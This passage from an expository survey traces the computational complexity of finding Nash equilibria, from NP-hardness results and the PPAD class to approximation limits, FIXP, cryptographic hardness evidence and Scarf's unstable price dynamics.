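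A program that guesses which actions the players use can solve those games immediately by starting with "all of them", because the equilibrium uses every action. Savani and von Stengel therefore gave one player twice as many actions and shuffled them at random. In the resulting games, the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long, and the guessing program must try about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ combinations on average.

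These examples show that two particular algorithms are slow, which is much weaker than showing that every algorithm is. In linear programming, for example, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems in 1972 on which a standard form of Dantzig's simplex method takes exponentially many steps, but seven years later Khachiyan found a different algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Savani and von Stengel thought it conceivable that the same would happen for Nash equilibria. Evidence that no fast algorithm exists had to come from reductions.

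### Equilibria with extra properties

NP was the obvious class to try. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that gives both players at least a specified payoff, or to report that there isn't one. Their proof, as Roughgarden presents it, turns the committee problem into a game. Suppose the task is again to choose fifteen compatible people from 150 employees. Each of two players names an employee and decides whether to be "nice" or "mean". The payoffs are:

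- If both are nice, each gets 1 for naming two different employees who are compatible, 1 + 1/30 for naming the same employee, and 0 for naming two who are incompatible.
- If they name the same employee and only one of them is mean, the mean player gets 15 and the nice player loses 15.
- In all other cases both get 0.

Suppose a harmonious committee exists. If both players are nice and name its members with equal probability, each earns 1/15 × (1 + 1/30) + 14/15 = 1 + 1/450. A player who switches to being mean names the same employee as the other with probability at most 1/15, so earns at most 1. A player who names someone outside the committee also earns at most 1, so this is an equilibrium.

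Conversely, any equilibrium in which both players get at least 1 + 1/450 reveals a committee. A player who named one employee much more than a fifteenth of the time would tempt the other to be mean, so each player must spread their choices over at least fifteen employees. The payoffs can be this high only if those employees are all compatible. A fast algorithm for finding high-payoff equilibria would therefore solve the committee problem.

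But the same game has other equilibria that are easy to find. If both players are mean, they get 0 whichever employees they name, and neither can earn more by becoming nice. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring a high payoff, and some games have no equilibrium that gives one. Gilboa and Zemel also showed that it is hard to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, notes that it is also NP-complete to find an equilibrium that uses a given action with positive probability.

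### Why NP-completeness does not fit

Finding any one equilibrium is a total search problem, meaning that every input has a solution and solutions are easy to check, so only finding one can be hard. (For games with more than two players, the task is to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, since the exact probabilities may be irrational.) In 1991 Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that such a problem is very unlikely to be NP-complete.

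To see why, suppose there were a reduction from the committee problem to the problem of finding an equilibrium. One fast procedure would turn any list of employees and their quarrels into a game, and another would turn any equilibrium of the game into either a committee or the answer "none exists". If a company has no harmonious committee, the game still has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and the second procedure must turn it into "none exists". Anyone who has this equilibrium can check it, run the second procedure and confirm that there is no committee.

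The equilibrium would therefore be a short proof that no committee exists. Because the committee problem is NP-complete, every instance of an NP problem that has no solution would then have a short, easily checked proof that it has none. That would mean NP = coNP, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP, the statement that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

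The travelling salesman problem is not a counterexample, because it is not total in the sense used here. A shortest tour of a set of cities always exists and finding one is NP-hard, but as Goldberg points out, there is no obvious fast way to check that a tour is the shortest. Factoring whole numbers is a better comparison. Every whole number above 1 has prime factors and we can check them quickly, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers finds them in polynomial time. This is why Daskalakis and colleagues say the study of Nash equilibria had to start over with a new class of problems.

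### The End-of-the-Line problem and PPAD

Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs of Existence*, introduced that class. The paper groups total search problems by the argument that guarantees their solutions. For fixed points and equilibria, the argument concerns directed graphs, which consist of nodes and one-way arrows between them. If one node is unbalanced, meaning it has unequal numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows, at least one other node must be unbalanced too.

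This is obvious when each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Such a graph consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes, and every path has two ends. For example, suppose the eight nodes are named by the three-bit strings. One path runs 000 → 101 → 110 → 011, another runs 111 → 010, and 001 and 100 point to each other in a loop. Given that 000 is the start of a path, the task is to find any other end, which could be 011, 111 or 010.

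Finding one is easy with eight nodes, but each additional bit doubles the number of possible names. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so names of only 100 bits are enough for about 10³⁰ nodes. Nobody could write out such a graph, but two small circuits can describe it. Each circuit takes an *n*-bit name as input and outputs another:

- *S* proposes a successor for each node.
- *P* proposes a predecessor for each node.

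The graph has an arrow from *v* to a different node *w* only if *S*(*v*) = *w* and *P*(*w*) = *v*. Requiring both conditions ensures that every node has at most one arrow in and one out, whatever the circuits compute, so no separate guarantee about the input is needed.

The End-of-the-Line problem is then: given *S* and *P*, and given that the node 00…0 has an arrow out but none in, find another node that is the start or end of a path. A solution always exists and is easy to check, since it takes only a few runs of the circuits to find a node's neighbours. Following the path from 00…0 will eventually reach one, but may take exponentially many steps. Any other path end will also do. (Insisting on the end of one particular path seems to make things much harder. Goldberg describes proofs that finding the specific equilibrium some path-following methods reach is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as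 any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.)

PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. The search for a three-coloured triangle belongs to PPAD when the triangulation is exponentially large and a circuit computes the colour of each point. The rooms are the nodes, and the arrows point the way a walker goes through each door with its yellow end on the left. A room with two doors then has one arrow in and one out, and a three-coloured room is the end of a path. Finding approximate fixed points and Nash equilibria is also in PPAD, because both reduce to Sperner's problem.

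In two-player games, the Lemke–Howson path gives a more direct reduction to End-of-the-Line. The reduction also requires a consistent way to assign directions to the steps. Roughgarden explains that the signs of certain determinants of the payoff tables provide one, so a searcher can tell which way to continue without remembering any earlier stops.

### The existence theorem came first

All of this depends on a solution being guaranteed to exist. Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument uses Nash's theorem at its central step, to show that the game built from an impossible committee still has an equilibrium. Without the theorem, the natural task would be to find an equilibrium or report that none exists, and their argument would not rule out that task being NP-complete. Because of the theorem, computer scientists knew to ask how hard it is to find an equilibrium that must exist, and its proof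 helped them find the class that problem belongs to.

Papadimitriou's classification applies the same method to other existence arguments. Daskalakis and colleagues list four that cover the known problems of this kind:

| Why a solution exists | Class |
|---|---|
| If a graph has a node with an odd number of edges, it has another | PPA |
| If a directed graph has an unbalanced node, it has another | PPAD |
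| Every directed graph without loops has a node with no arrow out | PLS |
| If *n* objects go into *n* − 1 boxes, two share a box | PPP |

*Total Functions in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Kleinberg, Korten and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach to problems beyond NP. One of its examples is finding a string of bits that is far from every codeword of an error-correcting code. A counting argument proves that such a string exists.

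The existence theorem came more than a decade before the algorithms, but it did not have to. For two-player games, Lemke and Howson's method both proves existence and finds an equilibrium, so someone could have discovered the two together. But a class like PPAD always requires some proof that its problems have solutions, and that proof can be useful even when it yields no fast algorithm. The arrows in End-of-the-Line, for example, come from proofs that are slow to carry out.

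Membership in PPAD gives only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, since easy problems belong to the class too. Papadimitriou proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as any other problem in the class. Whether the same was true of finding Nash equilibria remained open for another decade.

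## 2005 to 2026: the proof that equilibria are hard to find

In 2005 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four players. Proofs for three players followed, and in 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for two. Showing that the problem is in PPAD was the easier part, since Nash's map already turns the search for an equilibrium into a search for a Brouwer fixed point. The harder part was turning any End-of-the-Line problem into a game whose equilibria give the end of a path. Because of this reduction, a fast way to find equilibria would also solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

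### Drawing the paths inside a function

The construction starts from the two circuits *S* and *P*, which describe exponentially many nodes and the arrows between them. It first encodes the paths formed by these arrows in a continuous function. Goldberg explains a two-dimensional version, which divides a square into exponentially many tiny squares and colours most of them black. Each node becomes a short strip near the bottom of the square, and each arrow becomes a bridge that goes up from one node's strip, across, and down to the next node's. The strips and bridges are thin, with red along one side and yellow along the other. The height of a bridge encodes the names of both its nodes, so no two bridges overlap in their horizontal parts, and a small circuit can work out the colour of any tiny square by running *S* and *P* a few times.

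Each colour stands for the direction in which the function moves a point, for example (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for yellow and (−1, −1) for black. Near a border, the function averages the directions of the colours on either side. If red, yellow and black have weights *a*, *b* and *c*, the average is (*a* − *c*, *b* − *c*), which is zero only when the three weights are equal. The function therefore has fixed points only where all three colours meet. Along a strip they never do, because the red side and the yellow side each touch black separately. They meet where a strip stops, which is the end of a path. (The strip for the known starting node begins at the edge of the square, where it creates no fixed point.)

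On a flat surface, two bridges may have to cross, and all three colours would meet at the crossing. One remedy is to reconnect the bridges there so that each turns away from the other. This changes which start leads to which end but creates no new ends. Daskalakis and colleagues instead worked in a cube with four colours, where one bridge can pass over another.

### Games that do arithmetic

A circuit can compute such a function with simple arithmetic. It compares a point's coordinates with fixed numbers to find which tiny cube contains it, works out the colour, and adds the matching displacement. Daskalakis and colleagues replaced every gate of this circuit with a few players. Each player has two actions, "stop" and "go", and the player's probability of playing "go" is the number the gate passes on.

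Take a gate that multiplies. Players *x* and *y* hold the inputs, *z* holds the output, and a fourth player *w* mediates. Write *X*, *Y* and *Z* for the probabilities that *x*, *y* and *z* go. The payoffs are:

- If *w* stops, *w* earns 1 when *x* and *y* both go.
- If *w* goes, *w* earns 1 when *z* goes.
- *z* earns 1 for doing the opposite of *w*.

Suppose *X* = 0.6 and *Y* = 0.5. The players randomize independently, so *w* expects to earn 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by stopping and *Z* by going. If *Z* were 0.4, *w* would always go. Then *z* would do best by always stopping, which makes *Z* zero. If *Z* were 0.2, *w* would always stop and *z* would always go, which makes *Z* equal to 1. The only equilibrium value is *Z* = 0.3. Both of *w*'s actions then earn 0.3, and if *w* chooses evenly between them, *z* has no reason to change either. Since the payoffs of *x* and *y* do not depend on *w* or *z*,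 the gate does not affect its inputs, and *z* can serve as an input to other gates.

An addition gate changes only *w*'s payoff for stopping, which becomes 1 for each of *x* and *y* that goes. With inputs 0.6 and 0.3, the output is 0.9. With 0.6 and 0.5, stopping is worth 1.1 to *w*, more than going can be worth, so *w* always stops, *z* always goes, and the output is 1.

At the end of the circuit, three players hold the coordinates of *f*(*x*). Further payoffs make the three players who hold the coordinates of *x* copy those values. In any equilibrium of the whole game, *x* = *f*(*x*), so *x* is a fixed point and marks the end of a path.

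The comparison gate causes trouble because it can output anything when its two inputs are equal. Otherwise, it outputs 1 if the first input is larger and 0 if the second is larger. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that Nash's theorem makes this flaw unavoidable, whatever the payoffs. Suppose a gate output 0 for every input of at least 1/2 and 1 for every smaller input, and its output were fed back as its input. A value of 1/2 or more would have to be 0, and a smaller value would have to be 1, so the game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts the theorem. If the gate can output anything when its input is exactly 1/2, then 1/2 is a consistent value.

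The existence theorem thus limits what can be built in the hardness proof. The circuit may misread a point on the border between two tiny cubes, so Daskalakis and colleagues compute the function at many nearby points and average the results. This introduces a small error, but an approximate fixed point is enough to locate the end of a path.

### From hundreds of players to two

The resulting game has at least one player for every gate. A payoff table for a game with *n* players and two actions each contains *n* × 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10³² for 100 players. This game has a much shorter description because each player's payoff depends on the actions of only a few others. Such games are called graphical games.

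To get an ordinary table, Daskalakis and colleagues introduce three "lawyers" who play on behalf of the original players. They colour the players so that two players have different colours if either affects the other or both affect the same third player. Each lawyer represents the players of one colour. A lawyer with *m* clients has 2*m* actions, each of which names a client and one of that client's two actions. If a lawyer has 100 clients and one of them plays "go" with probability 0.3, the lawyer names that client's "go" with probability 0.003 and that client's "stop" with probability 0.007.

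A lawyer might prefer to name the clients who earn the most. To prevent this, the lawyers also play a side game similar to Matching Pennies, for much higher stakes, in which a lawyer who favours some clients can be exploited. In equilibrium, they divide their attention almost evenly among their clients.

A few months later, Chen and Deng noticed that the construction needs to multiply computed numbers only by constants, never by each other. In the multiplication gate above, *w* earns something for stopping only when *x* and *y* both go. A lawyer names one client at a time, so *x*, *y* and *w* need three separate lawyers. In an addition gate, *w*'s payoff is the sum of a part that depends on *x* and a part that depends on *y*, so one lawyer can represent both *x* and *y*. Without multiplication gates, two lawyers are enough. Daskalakis and colleagues call the result unexpected, partly because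 equilibrium probabilities are always rational in two-player games with rational payoffs but can be irrational with three players.

The problem stays hard when the payoffs are restricted. Goldberg reports that it is still PPAD-complete when every payoff is 0 or 1, or when no row or column of the table has more than ten non-zero entries. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that it also stays hard when small random noise is added to the payoffs, although such noise removes the bad cases of the simplex method, such as Klee and Minty's. The market prices whose existence Arrow and Debreu proved are also hard to compute. The paper adds that neither result shows that games or markets are hard to solve in practice.

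### Equilibria that could be stable

Someone who wants a prediction may not be content with just any equilibrium. If a game has no coincidental ties, the signs that give the Lemke–Howson paths a direction also give each equilibrium an index of +1 or −1. The two ends of a path have opposite signs, and the artificial starting point counts as −1, so the indices of the equilibria sum to +1. In von Stengel's three-row example, the equilibrium the path reached has index +1, as does the one at row 1 and column 4. The equilibrium that mixes rows 1 and 2 has index −1.

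Under a broad family of rules by which players might adjust their strategies, an isolated equilibrium can attract nearby play only if its index is +1. In September 2026, Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues determined how hard it is to find an equilibrium with index +1 in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*. PPADS is the variant of PPAD in which the end of a path counts as a solution but the start of another path does not. In the eight-node graph used earlier to illustrate End-of-the-Line, 011 and 010 would still be solutions, but 111 would not.

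PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody knows whether the two are equal. Finding an equilibrium that might be stable is therefore at least as hard as finding any equilibrium, and may be harder. An index of +1 does not guarantee stability under any particular rule, so players might still not settle into the equilibrium found.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

An ε-Nash equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε is a fraction of the largest possible gain. The original hardness proof covered only errors that shrink exponentially as the game grows. Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to errors that shrink like 1 divided by a power of *n*, the number of actions. They folded the coloured square into a cube with many more dimensions and only a few cells along each side. The number of cells is still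 exponential, but each cell is larger, so a coordinate can have a larger error without leaving its cell. Unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no algorithm can find ε-Nash equilibria in time polynomial in both *n* and 1/ε.

This still allowed an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in *n* for each fixed ε, such as *n* to the power 1/ε. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta had come close to one in 2003, using random sampling. They start from an exact equilibrium, which Nash's theorem guarantees, draw *k* actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let that player choose evenly among the draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, shows that if *k* exceeds 2 ln(4*n*)/ε², some set of draws changes no action's expected payoff against the other player by more than ε/2. Every drawn action was a best response before, so it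 is now within ε of the best.

It follows that some ε-Nash equilibrium consists of two lists of *k* actions, with each player choosing evenly from one list. The algorithm tries all pairs of lists until one works. This search is guaranteed to succeed because an exact equilibrium exists, but it doesn't require finding that equilibrium. The lists grow slowly with the number of actions, *n*. For ε = 0.3, 185 draws are enough for 1,000 actions and 338 for a million. The number of lists is roughly *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε², which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For *n* = 1,000, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for *n*³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

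*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that this method is close to the best possible. The result assumes the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", which states that solving End-of-the-Line takes time roughly exponential in *n*, where *n* is now the size of the two circuits. The proof turns such a problem into a two-player game with *N* actions per player, where *N* is about 2 to the power √*n*. Since log₂ *N* is about √*n*, a running time of *N* to the power log₂ *N* is about 2ⁿ. An algorithm much faster than the sampling method would therefore solve End-of-the-Line faster than the hypothesis allows. The result holds for some very small constant ε, which the proof does not specify.

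The reduction relies on two ideas. The first is to encode the points with an error-correcting code, so that any two differ in a large share of their coordinates. In older constructions, neighbouring points on a path differ in only a few coordinates, so a point could be wrong in just those places and still look almost fixed. The second idea is needed because each action can describe only about √*n* of a point's coordinates. Rubinstein adapts probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can test by reading a few places, so that the players can compute the function piece by piece.

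Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had earlier derived a similar bound in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) from a conjecture known as PCP for PPAD, which states roughly that approximately satisfying most of the gates in a circuit is as hard as satisfying all of them. Deng, Li and colleagues write in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) that a 2026 preprint by OpenAI reports a proof of the conjecture. The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD remains unproved.

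That hypothesis is modelled on an older one about 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Deng and colleagues note that 2026 preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report faster algorithms for 3-SAT, which would refute the older hypothesis. These results do not directly contradict the PPAD hypothesis, because they reduce the exponent only by factors that are powers of log *n*, which that hypothesis allows. But Rubinstein had defended the PPAD hypothesis partly on the grounds that researchers widely rely on the 3-SAT version, and the reported algorithms would weaken that argument. Rubinstein also argued that an algorithm that can only run the circuits, without looking inside them, needs exponentially many runs, and that argument still stands.

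### How small the error can be

In two-player games, researchers have slowly reduced the error that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee. One of the simplest algorithms guarantees an error of at most 1/2. It picks any action for player 1, finds player 2's best response to it, and then finds player 1's best response to that. Player 2 plays the response, and player 1 mixes evenly between the two actions. Each player then does as well as possible at least half the time and loses at most 1 the rest of the time. In Matching Pennies, if the algorithm starts from heads, player 1 mixes evenly between heads and tails while player 2 always shows tails. Player 1 earns 1/2 but could earn 1 by always showing tails. A guarantee of 1/2 therefore allows play that is far from the equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly.

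The guarantee improved to about 0.382 in 2007 and 0.339 in 2008, but did not improve again until *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) lowered it to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered it to about 0.310. OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. Li and Li began the work after receiving a manuscript that improved on 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

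Jaillet and Farina (2026) hold the record for symmetric games, about 0.293, with *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*. Their method uses only zero-sum games, which linear programming solves quickly. Let *A* be the table of payoffs. In an auxiliary zero-sum game, one player chooses two actions *i* and *j*, the other chooses an action *k*, and the first player receives *A*ᵢₖ − *A*ₖⱼ. If the value of this game is *v*, the second player's best strategy gives an equilibrium of the original game with error at most *v*, and the first player's gives one with error at most 1 − 2*v*. The smaller of these two bounds is never above 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then lower the error by mixing in solutions of more zero-sum games.

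For games with many players and short descriptions, the limits are much better understood. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) introduced a PPAD-complete problem about circuits that tolerate very large errors at each gate, and reduced it to several kinds of games. If every player in a two-action graphical game chooses by tossing a fair coin, each earns the average of the two actions' payoffs, which is at most 1/2 below the better one. The companion paper *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) showed that guaranteeing an error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard, so no fast method can guarantee less error than tossing coins unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

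Polymatrix games are a special case in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. When each player has two actions, finding an approximate equilibrium with an error below about 0.088 is PPAD-hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) lowers the best error guaranteed in polynomial time from 0.2 to 0.191. Under the stricter standard that players may not use any action whose expected payoff is more than ε below the best, the threshold between PPAD-hard and polynomial-time for these games is exactly ε = 1/3.

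| Type of game | Best polynomial-time error | Where it is hard to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.310 | Below some tiny constant, under the PPAD hypothesis |
| Two-action polymatrix | 0.191 | Below 0.088 |
| Two-action graphical | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| *k* players, full payoff table | 1 − 1/*k*, or slightly better | Below any constant under 1 if *k* is large enough, under the PPAD hypothesis |

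The last row includes the result of Deng and colleagues, who turn any game into a larger one in which the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. Unless the players' strategies reveal a good approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could earn nearly 1 by switching strategies. Since no player can gain more than 1, this rules out any useful guarantee that holds for every number of players.

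### Exact equilibria and irrational numbers

Chen and Deng could reduce the number of players to two because the construction does not need to multiply computed numbers. Multiplying them can force a solution to be irrational even when all the payoffs are whole numbers. For example, a few connected gates can require a player's probability *X* to equal 1 − *X*², and the only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. A two-player game with whole-number payoffs can't force an irrational solution, because the conditions that make a player indifferent are linear in the opponent's probabilities. With three players, those conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities.

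Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for such problems. A FIXP problem asks for an exact fixed point of a continuous function that a circuit computes from rational constants by adding, multiplying and taking maxima. Finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) notes that the problem's membership in FIXP follows directly from Nash's 1951 map, which uses only operations of this kind. If the circuits may multiply only by constants, the class is exactly PPAD.

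*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) cautions that FIXP is not directly comparable with classes like PPAD, because the solutions can be irrational. Goldberg reports that even finding probabilities close to those of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. For example, √10 + √11 exceeds √5 + √18 by less than 0.0002, and for longer sums nobody knows how many decimal places might be needed to tell which is larger. This comparison problem is not even known to be in NP.

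*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, November 2026) showed that this difficulty also arises in models of online advertising. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With a single item and no budget, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, so they need not predict others' behaviour. This changes when a budget covers many auctions. In one of the three models Shimizu studies, each advertiser controls spending by entering all the auctions with some probability and otherwise entering none.

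Suppose an advertiser has a budget of 1 and takes part with probability *x*. When it takes part, it pays 1 for one item, and another 1 for a second item only if a rival, who takes part with probability *y*, is also bidding. Its expected payment is *x*(1 + *y*), so it uses up its budget when *x* = 1/(1 + *y*). If other advertisers' budgets force *y* to equal *x*, then *x* = 1/(1 + *x*), which again gives 0.618. Shimizu proved that reciprocals of this kind, combined with adding and scaling, are enough to express every problem in FIXP. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore FIXP-complete in all three models.

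### What the hardness rests on

These proofs show that finding equilibria is as hard as finding the ends of exponentially long paths, but nobody has proved that finding those ends is hard. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, and this could be true even if P and NP differ. Goldberg accepts that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, both for this reason and because researchers in 2011 knew of only a handful of PPAD-complete problems but thousands of NP-complete ones.

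Part of the evidence that equilibria are hard to find is that mathematicians have searched for decades for a fast way to compute Brouwer fixed points without finding one. Daskalakis and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an algorithm that could skip to the end of every path that a pair of circuits can describe. The proofs about algorithms that only run the circuits also suggest that the problem is hard, but they don't cover algorithms that examine how the circuits work.

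Cryptography provides evidence that covers those algorithms too. It can make the path a long computation that nobody can shorten. For example, starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring, keeping only the remainder after division by 55, gives 3, 9, 26, 16, 36, and so on. Anyone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can jump ahead, but if the modulus is the product of two huge secret primes, the only known way to reach a distant term is to compute all the terms before it. If each node of a graph holds one term, the successor circuit only has to square a number and take the remainder.

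A searcher could cheat by naming an arbitrary number and presenting it as the last term. To prevent this, each node also carries a short proof that its term is correct, and the circuits ignore nodes whose proofs fail. Producing these proofs and updating them at every step requires cryptographic assumptions beyond the difficulty of the squaring. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen constructions of this type. The earliest, from 2015, relies on scrambling a program so that it still works but hides how it works. Later ones rely on more standard assumptions.

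The best known of these is learning with errors. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers, say (3, 5), and publishes random lists together with slightly wrong answers, working modulo 17. For the list (2, 7), the correct answer is 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes it 8. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret by solving linear equations. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) states the assumption that, with long lists and a large modulus, nobody can efficiently tell such answers from random numbers. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005 and proved, in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024 edition), that solving it would give a quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

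If learning with errors takes more than a certain subexponential amount of time, PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves. A weaker form of this assumption is enough if repeated squaring is also hard. A 2026 construction by Arka Rai Choudhuri uses a different lattice problem. These results also go beyond the worst case, because they give a way to generate random hard instances, which the reductions above turn into hard games. But the payoffs of such games encode cryptographic computations, so the results provide little evidence about how often hard games come up in economics.

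Batziou and colleagues extend this evidence to Alfred Tarski's 1955 theorem that every order-preserving function on a finite grid has a fixed point. The theorem guarantees equilibria in which no player randomizes, in games where each player wants to do more when the others do more. No polynomial-time algorithm can find these fixed points either, if any one of several cryptographic assumptions holds.

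The argument that PPAD is hard for ordinary computers relies on the general form of learning with errors. An attack that worked only on lattices with extra algebraic structure, or only on a quantum computer, would therefore not affect this argument. A complete break of learning with errors would still leave the constructions based on other assumptions, and it would not yield an algorithm for finding equilibria. However, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would refute the assumption that learning with errors is subexponentially hard.

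## 1960 to 2026: whether players reach equilibrium, and easier concepts

An equilibrium that is too hard to calculate could still be a good prediction if people reached it by trial and error. A computer could simulate any simple process of this kind, so if PPAD problems are hard, no such process can reach equilibrium quickly in every game. Players might still reach it eventually. Economists began studying whether they do, first in markets, long before the hardness results.

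### Prices that circle

Arrow and Debreu proved that market-clearing prices exist, but not that prices move toward them. In the usual account, a good's price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. By 1960 economists had proved that this process leads to equilibrium in some special cases, such as when there are two goods, or when a rise in one good's price always increases demand for the others. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave the first example where it fails, a market with three consumers and three goods.

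Consumer 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Consumer 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. At prices *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, consumer 1 has *p*₁ to spend and buys *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) of each good. Adding up what everyone wants of good 1 and subtracting the one unit available gives an excess demand of

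*p*₃/(*p*₃ + *p*₁) − *p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂).

The formulas for the other goods are the same with the numbers shifted. All three are zero only when the prices are equal.

Now let each price change at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good. The sum of the squared prices stays constant, because consumers spend exactly what their goods are worth. A few lines of algebra show that the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ is also constant. Suppose the prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2. Their squares sum to 3, so they could only become equal at 1, 1 and 1, where the product is 1. But the product stays at 0.28, so the prices circle the equilibrium forever.

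These tastes are extreme, but Scarf also found unstable markets with smoother tastes and judged instability to be "a relatively common phenomenon". Real markets might be unstable too. Alternatively, the price rule might be wrong, since it ignores saving and interest, or real consumers might be more alike than those in the examples. Laboratory experiments later gave some support to the price rule. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), people traded in markets built on Scarf's example, and average prices circled or converged as the model predicted, with the circling in the predicted direction. A later experiment, *Divergence and convergence in Scarf cycle environments*, found prices spiralling outward.

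In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that assuming consumers are rational doesn't rule out such behaviour. A market's excess demand varies continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and always has a total value of zero. According to the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some market of rational consumers, as long as no price is close to zero. Almost any pattern of price movements is therefore possible.

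The existence theorem still held because it needs little more than the same properties. In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Debreu (1975) used Kakutani's theorem to derive an equilibrium from them, adding a condition on what happens as prices approach zero. Debreu called the requirement that there be only one equilibrium "excessively strong" and described how economists had settled for a weaker one, that in almost all economies the equilibria are finite in number and shift only slightly when the data change slightly.

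Finding an equilibrium by computer was often easy in these models, even where price adjustment failed. With ten goods and each edge of the set of prices divided into 100 intervals, the grid has about four trillion points. Debreu reports that Scarf's path-following algorithm rarely needed more than 2,000 steps on such a grid and usually took under 15 seconds on a computer of the time.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

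A player in a real game can often see what others do without knowing what they want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule for adjusting strategies "uncoupled" if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind reaches equilibrium in every game, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium. The rule has to be smooth and deterministic, use only current strategies, and approach the equilibrium at an exponential rate from nearby points. (Players with Bayesian beliefs about each other fall outside this class, because their strategies depend on the history of play.)

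One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds gets 1, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose an uncoupled rule always converged. The point where player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.52 and the others mix evenly is not an equilibrium, because player 3 can exploit player 1's bias. But it becomes one if player 3 earns 13/12 instead of 1 for playing the first action against player 1's second, since both of player 3's actions are then worth 0.52. So player 1 must stay put there in the altered game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule can't use player 3's, so player 1 must stay put in the original game too.

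The same is true of any small bias, and of the other two players. When one player drifts away from the equilibrium, the rule doesn't pull that player back until the others have moved. The three rates at which players correct their own deviations are therefore all zero. Their sum, also zero, is the rate at which a small cloud of points around the equilibrium changes volume. The cloud would have to shrink if the rule drew all nearby points to the equilibrium exponentially fast, so the rule can't do that.

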